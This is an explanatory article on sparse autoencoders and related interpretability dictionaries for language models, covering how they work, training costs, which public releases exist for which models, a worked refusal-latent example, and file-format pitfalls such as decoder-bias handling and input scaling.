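# Sharing trained interpretability dictionaries: file formats, public releases and private holdings

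## What a trained dictionary is and why researchers share them

A trained dictionary is a tool for looking inside a language model. It converts the long vector of numbers that the model computes at some internal point into a short list of active entries, many of which people can match to something recognisable in the text. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Dictionaries are a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations. Researchers use them to inspect and monitor models, trace how they reach an answer, and steer their output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs in natural language processing alone. Training a full set of dictionaries for a large model costs more than most groups can afford, and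 much of this research therefore depends on dictionaries that others have trained and published.

### Activations and the trouble with neurons

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers the model computes while processing a text are its activations.

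The residual stream is the vector that runs from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because all the layers communicate through the residual stream, researchers usually choose it as the hook point, the named place in a model from which they collect activations.

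It is often hard to interpret activations one number at a time, for instance by looking for the kind of text that makes a single MLP neuron's activation large. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that one of them is active reveals very little about the text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model studied at the AI company Anthropic that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

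The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the activation space and letting the directions overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues describe one such cause, using an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. Either explanation gives researchers reason to look for meaningful directions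 in the activations without expecting them to line up with neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns such directions from examples. It has two steps, which *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) writes in the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector at the hook point, with d entries. The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed vector b_dec (the decoder bias), multiplies the result by the encoder matrix W_enc, and adds a second fixed vector b_enc (the encoder bias). The function σ then sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive ones too. The output z has m entries, usually many more than d, and nearly all of them are zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one learned direction in the activation space, and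 z_i is the strength with which direction i is present on this token. Adding up the active columns, each times its strength, and putting b_dec back gives x̂, the reconstruction of x. (Published files differ in how they treat the biases, the scaling of x and the choice of σ.)

A latent is one entry of the dictionary, together with its row in the encoder and its column in the decoder. Many papers call it a feature, but Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) prefer "latent" in *Gemma Scope* because it separates what the SAE has learned from whatever features the model really uses, which is a useful distinction.

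In the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, d was 512 and m was 4,096. There are infinitely many ways to build a 512-entry vector out of 4,096 directions, so accurate reconstruction alone would settle nothing. Sparsity is what narrows the choice. A common training objective is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the latents' strengths, and λ sets how heavily sparsity counts against accuracy. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors and found that more data made the latents look sharper.

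Latents are given meanings only after this procedure, when a person or another language model reads the texts on which a latent is strongest and writes a short latent label. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a latent that is active on a passage about cooking starch and whose direction favours output words such as "food", "Foods" and "products". A label about food is a fair guess, but it still needs to be tested on fresh text.

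Almost every published dictionary comes with two numbers. One is L0, the average number of latents active per token. Google DeepMind's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a model card for one set of dictionaries, gives target L0 values of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. These dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million latents, so even the densest uses under one percent of its latents on a typical token. A low L0 makes the list of active latents for each token short enough to read, but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

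The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures that accuracy. It is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation over the dataset and E is the mean over tokens. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that scores 1 does no better than the average. Both numbers are easy to over-read. FVU weights each direction by its variance, and in some models a single direction has nearly all of it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance, yet leave 33% unexplained once that one direction is set aside. FVU also takes no account of how much an error matters to the model. Lieberum and colleagues therefore put the reconstruction back into the running model and measured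 how much worse its predictions became. Residual-stream SAEs did consistently more damage than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although their FVU was roughly the same. And as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity only, so a good score on both is no proof that the latents mean anything.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives. The other kinds of trained dictionary keep the sparse list in the middle but have different inputs and outputs. A transcoder takes the input of a model component, usually an MLP, and predicts that component's output, so its latents describe a step of computation. A cross-layer transcoder covers all the layers, and each of its latents takes its input from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A crosscoder learns one shared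 set of latents for several layers or several models and uses it to reconstruct all their activations.

### Why a dictionary fits one model and one hook point

A file of SAE weights is generally tied to one model, even though it resembles a general-purpose list of concepts with a direction for each. The simplest obstacle to using it with another model is size, because W_enc takes a vector of exactly d entries and models differ in width. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) notes that models also differ in how they split text into tokens and in the scale of their activations.

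Two models of equal width would still need separate dictionaries. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply a rotation R to a model's whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Where the original model has the vector x, the rotated copy has Rx, so the directions in a dictionary trained on the original no longer line up with the copy's vectors. The correct decoder for the copy would be R times W_dec. When different groups have trained two models separately, nobody knows R, and there is no guarantee that any single rotation relates them.

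Coordinates in real models are a little less arbitrary than this. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that individual coordinates have some special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm. That still gives no reason to expect coordinate 300 to do the same job in two models. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the idea that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms and recurring patterns, but weaker support for the stronger claim that their internal representations converge on one form. A dictionary trained on one model could work on another only if the stronger claim were true and the coordinates also matched.

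The hook point matters for much the same reason. Every block adds to the residual stream, so the stream's content changes with depth, and attention and MLP outputs are different quantities altogether. Lieberum and colleagues found that the typical size of activations varied by several orders of magnitude between places in the same model. Using a dictionary at the wrong layer is an easy mistake to miss, because the residual stream has the same width at every layer. A dictionary for layer 12 will run on layer 20 without an error message, but the latents it returns will mean little.

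Some of the work that goes into a dictionary can be reused for another model. A chat model that starts from a base model's weights keeps much of its internal layout, so McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, made SAEs for chat models by training the base model's SAEs a little further on chat data. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from different families. It retained 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieved on average. Each model still has its own encoder and decoder, and a new model needs its own pair trained, but the numbering of the latents and their labels carry over. That would save a good deal of labelling work if it holds for larger models, but it does not make an existing SAE file usable on a different model.

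### What training costs

Each new model therefore needs new dictionaries. Training one dictionary takes a modest amount of compute. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind could process a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, the 8 billion tokens they used for an SAE of this size take roughly a day, not counting the time needed to run the language model to produce the activations.

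Training dictionaries takes a lot of compute because researchers need them at every layer to follow a computation through a model. Lieberum and colleagues therefore considered a comprehensive suite essential. Their first Gemma Scope release, for Google's Gemma 2 models, has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Training it took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the figure at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study.

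The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, an amount Google DeepMind compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. This was to save money, as the team estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model once to regenerate them. Activations for 8 billion tokens at one hook point in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. At the same numerical precision, the two weight matrices of a 131,000-latent SAE trained on them take up less than 4 gigabytes, small enough to download in minutes.

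Gemma Scope 2, for the newer Gemma 3 models, involved about 110 petabytes of stored data, some five times as much as the first release, and over a trillion trained parameters in total, according to DeepMind figures quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Part of the growth comes from dictionaries that span several layers. For a 26-layer model, a set of ordinary transcoders needs 26 encoders and 26 decoders. A cross-layer transcoder needs 26 encoders and 351 decoders, one for every pairing of a layer with itself or a later one, which at equal width means about seven times as many parameters. Barez and colleagues, citing earlier work by Ameisen and colleagues, report that a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 9B takes roughly 3,844 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 160 days on a single chip.

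McDougall and colleagues found ways to save resources, for example by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes a comprehensive suite for a large model as highly resource-intensive. Labelling adds more work, since a suite can have millions of latents and each needs a description.

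The group that trains a dictionary bears nearly all of its cost, and sharing it with another user costs almost nothing. Researchers who want to check a published claim about a particular latent also need the original file, because training their own dictionary may not reproduce that latent. Barez and colleagues warn that two runs of the same recipe can produce substantially different dictionaries when they use different training seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

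Three obstacles limit this sharing. Groups save their dictionaries in incompatible formats, so a file that works in one library may fail in another, or load without an error but give different numbers. Many releases leave out the settings, data, code or licence that a user needs to run the dictionary correctly or retrain it. And some of the best-known dictionaries are private, like the commercial models they describe, so outsiders can read the findings but cannot run the dictionaries.

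## Finding a dictionary for a given model

Researchers often study a particular model because someone has already published dictionaries for it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares interpretability methods on several models trained to have quirks, but its SAE results cover only the versions of Google's Gemma 3 1B, because few other models have ready-made SAEs. Someone who has already chosen a model has to find out whether a dictionary exists for it and covers the right layers.

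No index is complete, so it helps to look in three places. Decode Research's *SAELens* is an open-source library for training and loading SAEs, and its website lists the SAEs it can load by name. The entry *qwen3.5-27b*, for example, covers one of Alibaba's models and gives the hook point and width of 128 SAEs, two for each of the model's 64 layers. Searching for the "saelens" tag on Hugging Face, where most groups store their files, brings up more dictionaries, but only those whose publishers used the tag. On the Neuronpedia website, people can browse latents, labels and example texts without downloading anything.

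Neuronpedia's catalogue is the easiest of the three to read, but it can mislead readers about which dictionaries exist. For Qwen3.5-27B, it has only the layer 31 SAE, according to Lin and Chanin (2026) in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, although SAEs for all 64 layers can be downloaded. In October 2026, its list of models included DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but none of its SAE releases had that model in the title. A Hugging Face repository for the same model, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, contains Jacobian lenses, which are linear maps computed from the model's gradients, not trained dictionaries.

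### What is available

The early sets cover small models. In early 2024 Joseph Bloom published 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes them and reports their accuracy by layer. OpenAI published its own SAEs for GPT-2 Small the same year. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses a version with 32,768 latents, and Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* shows one with 131,072. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses OpenAI's SAEs for every sublayer of GPT-2 Small, and a similar set by Marks and colleagues for Pythia-70M, one of the small research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Hugging Face lists EleutherAI's own dictionaries for Pythia-160M, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, among others.

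Larger suites followed Gemma Scope in 2024. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They describe all 256 as SAEs, but only 192 are ordinary SAEs. The other 64, at one of the four positions covered in each layer, are transcoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* extends the approach to all ten Gemma 3 models, which are base and chat versions of five sizes. Alibaba's Qwen team then released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), on 30 April according to AI Beat (2026). It has 544 SAEs for seven models, in 14 groups that each contain one SAE per layer at a single width and sparsity.

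Goodfire, an interpretability startup, has concentrated on single layers of large models. It released SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*) and two more for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 that spring (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*).

Many of the other dictionaries come from individuals. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* page lists a September 2025 set by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's open-weight model of that name. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) credits Adam Karvonen with SAEs for four Qwen3 models and Bartosz Cywiński with one for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 32B. David Chanin trained SAEs for the smaller Olmo 3 model and for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models.

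| Publisher | Date | Models | Hook points and layers | Width, and L0 where published | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | Early 2024 | GPT-2 Small | Residual stream, all 12 layers | 24,576; L0 12–71 | SAE |
| OpenAI | 2024 | GPT-2 Small | Every sublayer | 32,768 or 131,072 | SAE |
| EleutherAI | From 2024 | Pythia-160M, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | See each repository | 768–131K (Pythia); 32 or 64 times the activation size (Llama) | SAE |
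| Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, every layer | 16K–1M | SAE, transcoder |
| He and colleagues (Fudan University) | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B base | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, all 32 layers | 32K or 128K | SAE, transcoder |
| Goodfire | January 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Layer 50 (70B), layer 19 (8B) | L0 121 (70B), 91 (8B) | SAE |
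| Goodfire | April 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 671B | Layer 37 | – | SAE |
| Andy Arditi | September 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Residual stream, including layer 11 | 131K | SAE |
| Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) | 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M–27B, base and chat | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, every layer | 16K–1M; L0 10–150 | SAE, transcoder, crosscoder; cross-layer transcoder for 270M and 1B |
| Alibaba (*Qwen-Scope*) | April 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B–35B | Residual stream, every layer | 32K–128K; L0 50 or 100 | SAE |
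| Adam Karvonen | On Neuronpedia May 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 14B, 32B | Residual stream, one middle layer each | 65K | SAE |
| Bartosz Cywiński | On Neuronpedia May 2026 | Olmo 3 32B | Residual stream, layer 32 | 131K | SAE |
| David Chanin | On Neuronpedia June 2026 | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B; Qwen3.5 0.8B and 4B | Residual stream, one middle layer each | 65K (131K for Gemma 4 31B) | SAE |
| David Chanin | On Neuronpedia by June 2026 | Olmo 3 7B | Residual stream, layers 4, 16 and 28 | 65K; L0 100 | SAE |

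Anyone who plans to redistribute a dictionary or build a product on it should check its licence, which release announcements usually omit. Goodfire calls its Llama and R1 SAEs open-source, but neither announcement names a licence, and Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 doesn't either. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B*, which announces a small one-layer SAE, is unusual in naming one (Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification). On Hugging Face, the licence is normally a tag above the description. The language model has its own licence, which may be stricter.

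### Choosing among a model's dictionaries

A well-covered model such as Gemma 3 4B has hundreds of files to choose from, and the first choice is between dictionaries trained on the base version and those trained on the chat version. A base-model dictionary will usually run on the chat model, but it may lack a latent for something that the further training on conversations introduced, so matching the version is safer where possible. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for both versions of every model, whereas Qwen-Scope covers six base models and only one chat model, Qwen3.5-27B.

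The training text matters too. Goodfire trained an earlier Llama SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, and its 2025 releases build on that approach. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs that a different Alibaba team trained for Qwen3 chat models by running those models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. These SAEs match the chat models' weights, but their training included few of the situations in which people use those models.

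The number of layers that need dictionaries depends on the question. One well-chosen layer is often enough to find a latent for some behaviour and try steering with it. Tracing how one latent leads to another requires dictionaries for every layer, usually transcoders. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 supports both uses. It has dictionaries at many widths and sparsity levels for four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. The remaining layers have dictionaries with widths of about 16,000 and 262,000, at two sparsity levels each. The team recommends the four-layer set for finding latents connected to a behaviour, and the all-layer transcoders for tracing circuits.

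A wider dictionary can have latents for more specific things, but it may also split one useful broad latent into several narrow ones. In the Alibaba team's tests on Qwen3-1.7B, attention-output SAEs with 65,000 latents were less stable at preserving the model's performance than ones with 16,000 at the same L0. The team suspects splitting is the cause but did not test this directly. Google DeepMind suggests the 262,000-latent residual-stream SAEs for most purposes. It advises some users to choose the narrow transcoders for circuit work, where the computation needed grows quickly with width.

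The Alibaba team found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. Depth also affects L0. Bloom used the same sparsity penalty at every layer of GPT-2 Small, and the average number of active latents still rose from 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth.

Gemma Scope 2 labels its sparsity levels with words that indicate L0 only approximately. The top level means an L0 of 90–150 in the announcement but 60–150 on the card for the 4B chat model, where McDougall and colleagues direct users to a settings file for the exact number. For the two mixture-of-experts models in Qwen-Scope, the narrow SAEs have an L0 of 50 and the wide ones an L0 of 100, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

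Most users can ignore multi-layer dictionaries at first. When each layer has its own residual-stream SAE, the same concept may appear as different latents at layers 10 and 20, and someone has to match them. A crosscoder removes that step for the layers it covers, which in Gemma Scope 2 are the four layers of the main set. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes, 270M and 1B, so users can study only fairly simple behaviour with them.

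### An example: refusals in a chat model

A researcher may want to know which latents are active when a chat model declines a harmful request, and whether changing them changes its behavior. The closest match by subject is the Alibaba team's suite for Qwen3 chat models, which comes with a refusal experiment. It covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models but only layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model. However, in its June 2026 paper the team promised the weights only "in the coming months", and Neuronpedia's catalogue had no entry for the suite in October.

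That leaves three good candidates. Goodfire's SAE is for the most capable model, Llama 3.3 70B, but that model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, and the SAE covers only layer 50. If the refusal is determined well before that layer, the SAE will show the result but not how it came about. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of the 27B chat model at two sparsity levels. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the 4B chat model, which fits on one ordinary GPU, and offers a choice of widths. It is probably the best place to start if a 4B model refuses reliably enough to be worth studying.

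The files for Gemma 3 4B are in folders named after the hook point. The folder *resid_post* has residual-stream SAEs for four selected layers (approximately 9, 17, 22 and 29), and *resid_post_all* has them for all 34 layers. McDougall and colleagues recommend *resid_post*, with a width of 64K or 256K and medium sparsity (an L0 of 30–60). The 64K SAE at layer 17 is a sensible first download.

The sample code on the card is wrong for this model. It requests layer 12, which is not one of the four layers for this model, and the card also says the folder contains SAEs for the 270M base model. Both details fit the 270M model, which has 18 layers, so the text was probably copied from another card.

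The next step is to find the relevant latents. The Alibaba team started with one example, a request for help with hacking that the model refused. They ran the SAE on the reply's tokens and looked for latents that were active often and strongly. This is quick, but a single example cannot distinguish a latent for refusing from one for apologising or for computer security. *Qwen-Scope* describes a better method, which compares each latent's average activation across two groups of texts. For refusal, one group could be harmful requests that the model refuses and the other harmless requests on similar topics that it answers. Latents with a large difference are the candidates.

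To test a candidate, the researcher adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream while the model is running:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original vector, d is the latent's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α should produce more refusals, even of harmless requests, and a negative one fewer. The Alibaba team counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. This wrongly includes replies that apologise and then give full instructions, so it is worth reading a sample of the replies as well.

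If a search at layer 17 finds nothing, the other three layers and the wider SAEs are the obvious next options. A base-model dictionary may be worth trying on a chat model that has no dictionary of its own. *REINS-SAE*, a set of SAEs from a 2026 conference paper on strengthening refusals, covers every layer of the Qwen3.5 2B and 4B base models.

### Where coverage runs out

Dictionary suites that cover every layer are available only for models of up to about 35 billion parameters. The largest are Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen-Scope for Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Larger models, and most recent models below that size, typically have dictionaries for only one layer. The June 2026 list by Lin and Chanin has 14 new SAEs on Neuronpedia, each for a single layer near the middle of its model. Three come from Qwen-Scope, which has SAEs for the remaining layers available elsewhere, but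 many of the others have no SAEs for other layers.

The choice of hook points is also limited. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, as do the SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss-20b in the table. Researchers who want to study attention or MLP outputs throughout a model with several billion parameters mostly have to use Gemma 2, Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1 8B. Scattered exceptions include Kroonen AI's SAE for the MLP output at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B. Its description, *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, mentions a second SAE for a fine-tuned version of the model. The two SAEs were meant to be compared, but the second is not public.

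Mixture-of-experts models are a larger problem, because many of the biggest open-weight models use this design. A mixture-of-experts layer has many parallel MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Public dictionaries exist for Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek R1. The Qwen and gpt-oss SAEs use the residual stream, where the outputs of the chosen experts have already been added together. These SAEs can help show what information is present after a layer, but not which expert supplied it.

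A handful of dictionaries are available for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. R1 has some, as do two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Fudan University's OpenMOSS team made SAEs for the 8B Llama version, which Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* dates to February 2025, and *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?* uses one from EleutherAI for the 1.5B Qwen version. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by a user named daMS2005, offers SAEs for four layers of Olmo's reasoning model. These were trained on about 20 million tokens of general and instruction text, compared with 300 million for each of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, and their latents have no labels.

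Results from ordinary chat models may not carry over to reasoning models. Goodfire's usual method of steering from the first token failed on R1's chain of thought. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this phrase as part of the prompt. It had not studied the effect systematically, but this is a reason to want dictionaries specifically for reasoning models.

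R1, at 671 billion parameters, appears to be the largest open-weight model with a public dictionary. Both of its SAEs are for layer 37 of 61, one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. Few researchers can run a model of this size, so Goodfire also published databases of the texts on which each latent is most active. Researchers can use these to look up what a latent seems to respond to, but not to test it on new text or steer with it. Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* notes that the first upload of one SAE was wrong and was replaced on 17 April, so copies downloaded before then may be the wrong version.

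Some larger dictionaries are private. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire used the SAE to steer the model's chain of thought during generation. The post does not announce a release, and in September 2026 Goodfire's Hugging Face page had six public models, none for Kimi.

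Moonshot's newer models seem to have no public dictionary. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* dates the release of Kimi K3's weights to 27 July 2026 and K3.1 Pro's to 4 November. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, uses a different attention mechanism from K3 in 24 of its 93 layers, so a dictionary for K3 would need testing before being used on K3.1 Pro.

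Model size does not fully explain the gap. Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking in about six hours, using ten machines with eight GPUs each. That is expensive for a university group, but a large company can easily afford it. For now, most outside research with dictionaries has to use models that are much smaller than the best open-weight ones or well over a year old.

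### Who publishes, and how much depends on them

Very few organisations produce the large suites. Google DeepMind and Alibaba cover their own models, and Fudan's OpenMOSS team covers one of Meta's. OpenAI's main contribution for language models is still its 2024 set for GPT-2 Small. Nearly all public dictionaries for the biggest models come from Goodfire. Without its releases, the largest model in the table would have 35 billion parameters instead of 671 billion. Goodfire has not updated any of the six models on its Hugging Face page since August 2025, so its public coverage has not kept up with its private work.

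Individuals often release SAEs for new models sooner, but they have less money and cover fewer layers. Chanin trained SAEs for two of the Qwen3.5 models with computing time donated by Modal, a cloud company. Arditi's other SAEs, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, came out of a project on harmful personas in open-weight models, and Neuronpedia lists layers 3, 7 and 11 among those for Llama. Such sets reflect what one person needed at the time, but they can still be very useful. Although *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* covers a single layer, its training used 200 million tokens and it has a labelled catalogue of latents related to reasoning.

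Individual uploaders are also responsible for their own quality control. *qwen3 0.6b SAE*, a set meant to cover all 28 layers of a small Qwen model, was uploaded layer by layer as each one finished training. Renaming the repository partway through caused the training run to restart, and the SAE for layer 17 came out noticeably worse than the others. The uploader explains this in the description and promises a fix, but someone who downloaded only the weights would not know about the problem.

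A new model may not get the same coverage as its predecessors. Google DeepMind released full suites for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but has since given SAE research a lower priority. In October 2026, the only SAEs for Gemma 4 in Neuronpedia's catalogue were Chanin's, which covered one layer in each of three models.

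## What a file must specify to give the same result elsewhere

A researcher who reuses a dictionary has to get the same numbers from it as the group that trained it. The file usually contains two matrices, one or two bias vectors and sometimes a vector of thresholds. The researcher also needs to know how to combine these arrays and which activations to put in. Groups differ on both, and most mistakes, such as using the wrong layer, produce no error message. Decode Research points out that SAELens dictionaries, for example, accept any tensor of the right width.

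### A worked example

A toy dictionary with three latents can show what can go wrong. Each activation has two entries, and the decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same directions and has no bias of its own. During training, the group multiplied each activation by 0.5, subtracted the decoder bias b_dec = (0.5, 0), and then computed each latent's score (the encoder's output before any selection). They set scores of 0.8 or less to zero.

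For the input (3, 1), scaling gives (1.5, 0.5), and subtracting b_dec leaves (1, 0.5). The three scores are 1, 0.5 and −1. Only the first is above the threshold, so z = (1, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first direction by 1 and adds b_dec, which gives (1.5, 0). Dividing by 0.5 undoes the scaling, so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared error is 1.

Each of the other rows below changes one step and leaves the rest alone.

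| Procedure | z | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| b_dec not subtracted | (1.5, 0, 0) | (4, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| b_dec subtracted twice | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| No scaling of input or output | (2.5, 1, 0) | (3, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| No threshold (plain ReLU) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (3, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Threshold subtracted from the score | (0.2, 0, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 3.56 | 1 |

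Someone who forgets to subtract b_dec gets the right latent at the wrong strength, and the reconstruction error doubles. Forgetting the scaling is harder to spot because the error falls to zero, below that of the correct procedure, even though twice as many latents are active and the first is 2.5 times too strong. A threshold of 0.8 on the scaled activations corresponds to 1.6 on the original ones, so skipping the scaling effectively halves the threshold. A test of a downloaded dictionary therefore has to count active latents as well as measure reconstruction error.

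### Names and shapes of the arrays

The same array has different names in different files. The decoder bias is *b_dec* in SAELens and *b_D* in OpenMOSS's *Models*, a reference page for the Fudan team's library. In Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* it is *bias*, which is easy to mistake for the encoder bias, a separate array in the same file.

The matrices can also be stored in either orientation. Kroonen AI's encoder has 16,384 rows, one per latent, and 4,096 columns. In OpenMOSS's library, the encoder has one column per latent because the code computes xW, with x as a row vector, instead of the usual Wx, with x as a column vector. Mixing up the two normally causes an immediate error because the sizes don't match.

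A square matrix loaded in the wrong orientation doesn't cause an error. EleutherAI's narrowest dictionaries for Pythia-160M have 768 latents, and the model's activations also have 768 entries, so the code will run with either orientation. Some transcoders have a skip connection, an extra matrix that maps the component's input straight to its predicted output, and this matrix is square whenever the input and output have the same width.

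A program may also run with an array missing. For example, a transcoder without its skip matrix still produces an output of the right size. OpenMOSS's library has an optional second encoder matrix, which multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1. Code that reads only the four usual arrays would ignore this matrix and return scores that are too large.

### The decoder bias

Most descriptions of an SAE include subtracting b_dec from the activation before encoding, but *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a "standard SAE" without this step, and OpenMOSS's code omits it too. The word "standard" in a settings file therefore doesn't show whether to subtract b_dec. Neuronpedia's configuration for one of Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs lists the architecture as "standard" and the activation function as "relu", with no entry for the bias or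 for input scaling.

It is always possible to convert from one form to the other, because

W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)

The expression in brackets on the right is a fixed vector, so it can serve as a new encoder bias. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted b_dec while training the Gemma Scope SAEs, then absorbed it into the encoder bias in this way before release. Users of the released files should therefore not subtract b_dec again. In the toy example, subtracting it twice pushes all the scores below the threshold, so the reconstruction is just b_dec.

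The Gemma Scope team did not subtract b_dec from the input to its transcoders. A transcoder's b_dec belongs to the MLP's output, which is a different quantity from the input, so there is no reason to subtract it. SAELens controls this with the *apply_b_dec_to_input* setting, and a file should record its value even when it is the default.

### Input scaling

Many groups rescale activations before training because their typical size varies too much between layers for the same training settings to work everywhere. Lieberum and colleagues divided by a constant that made the mean squared length of the vectors 1. OpenMOSS's library also uses one constant for the whole dataset by default, but makes the average length √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Gemma 2 2B's vectors have 2,304 entries, so √d is 48, and two groups could both describe their inputs as normalised while differing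 in scale by a factor of about 48.

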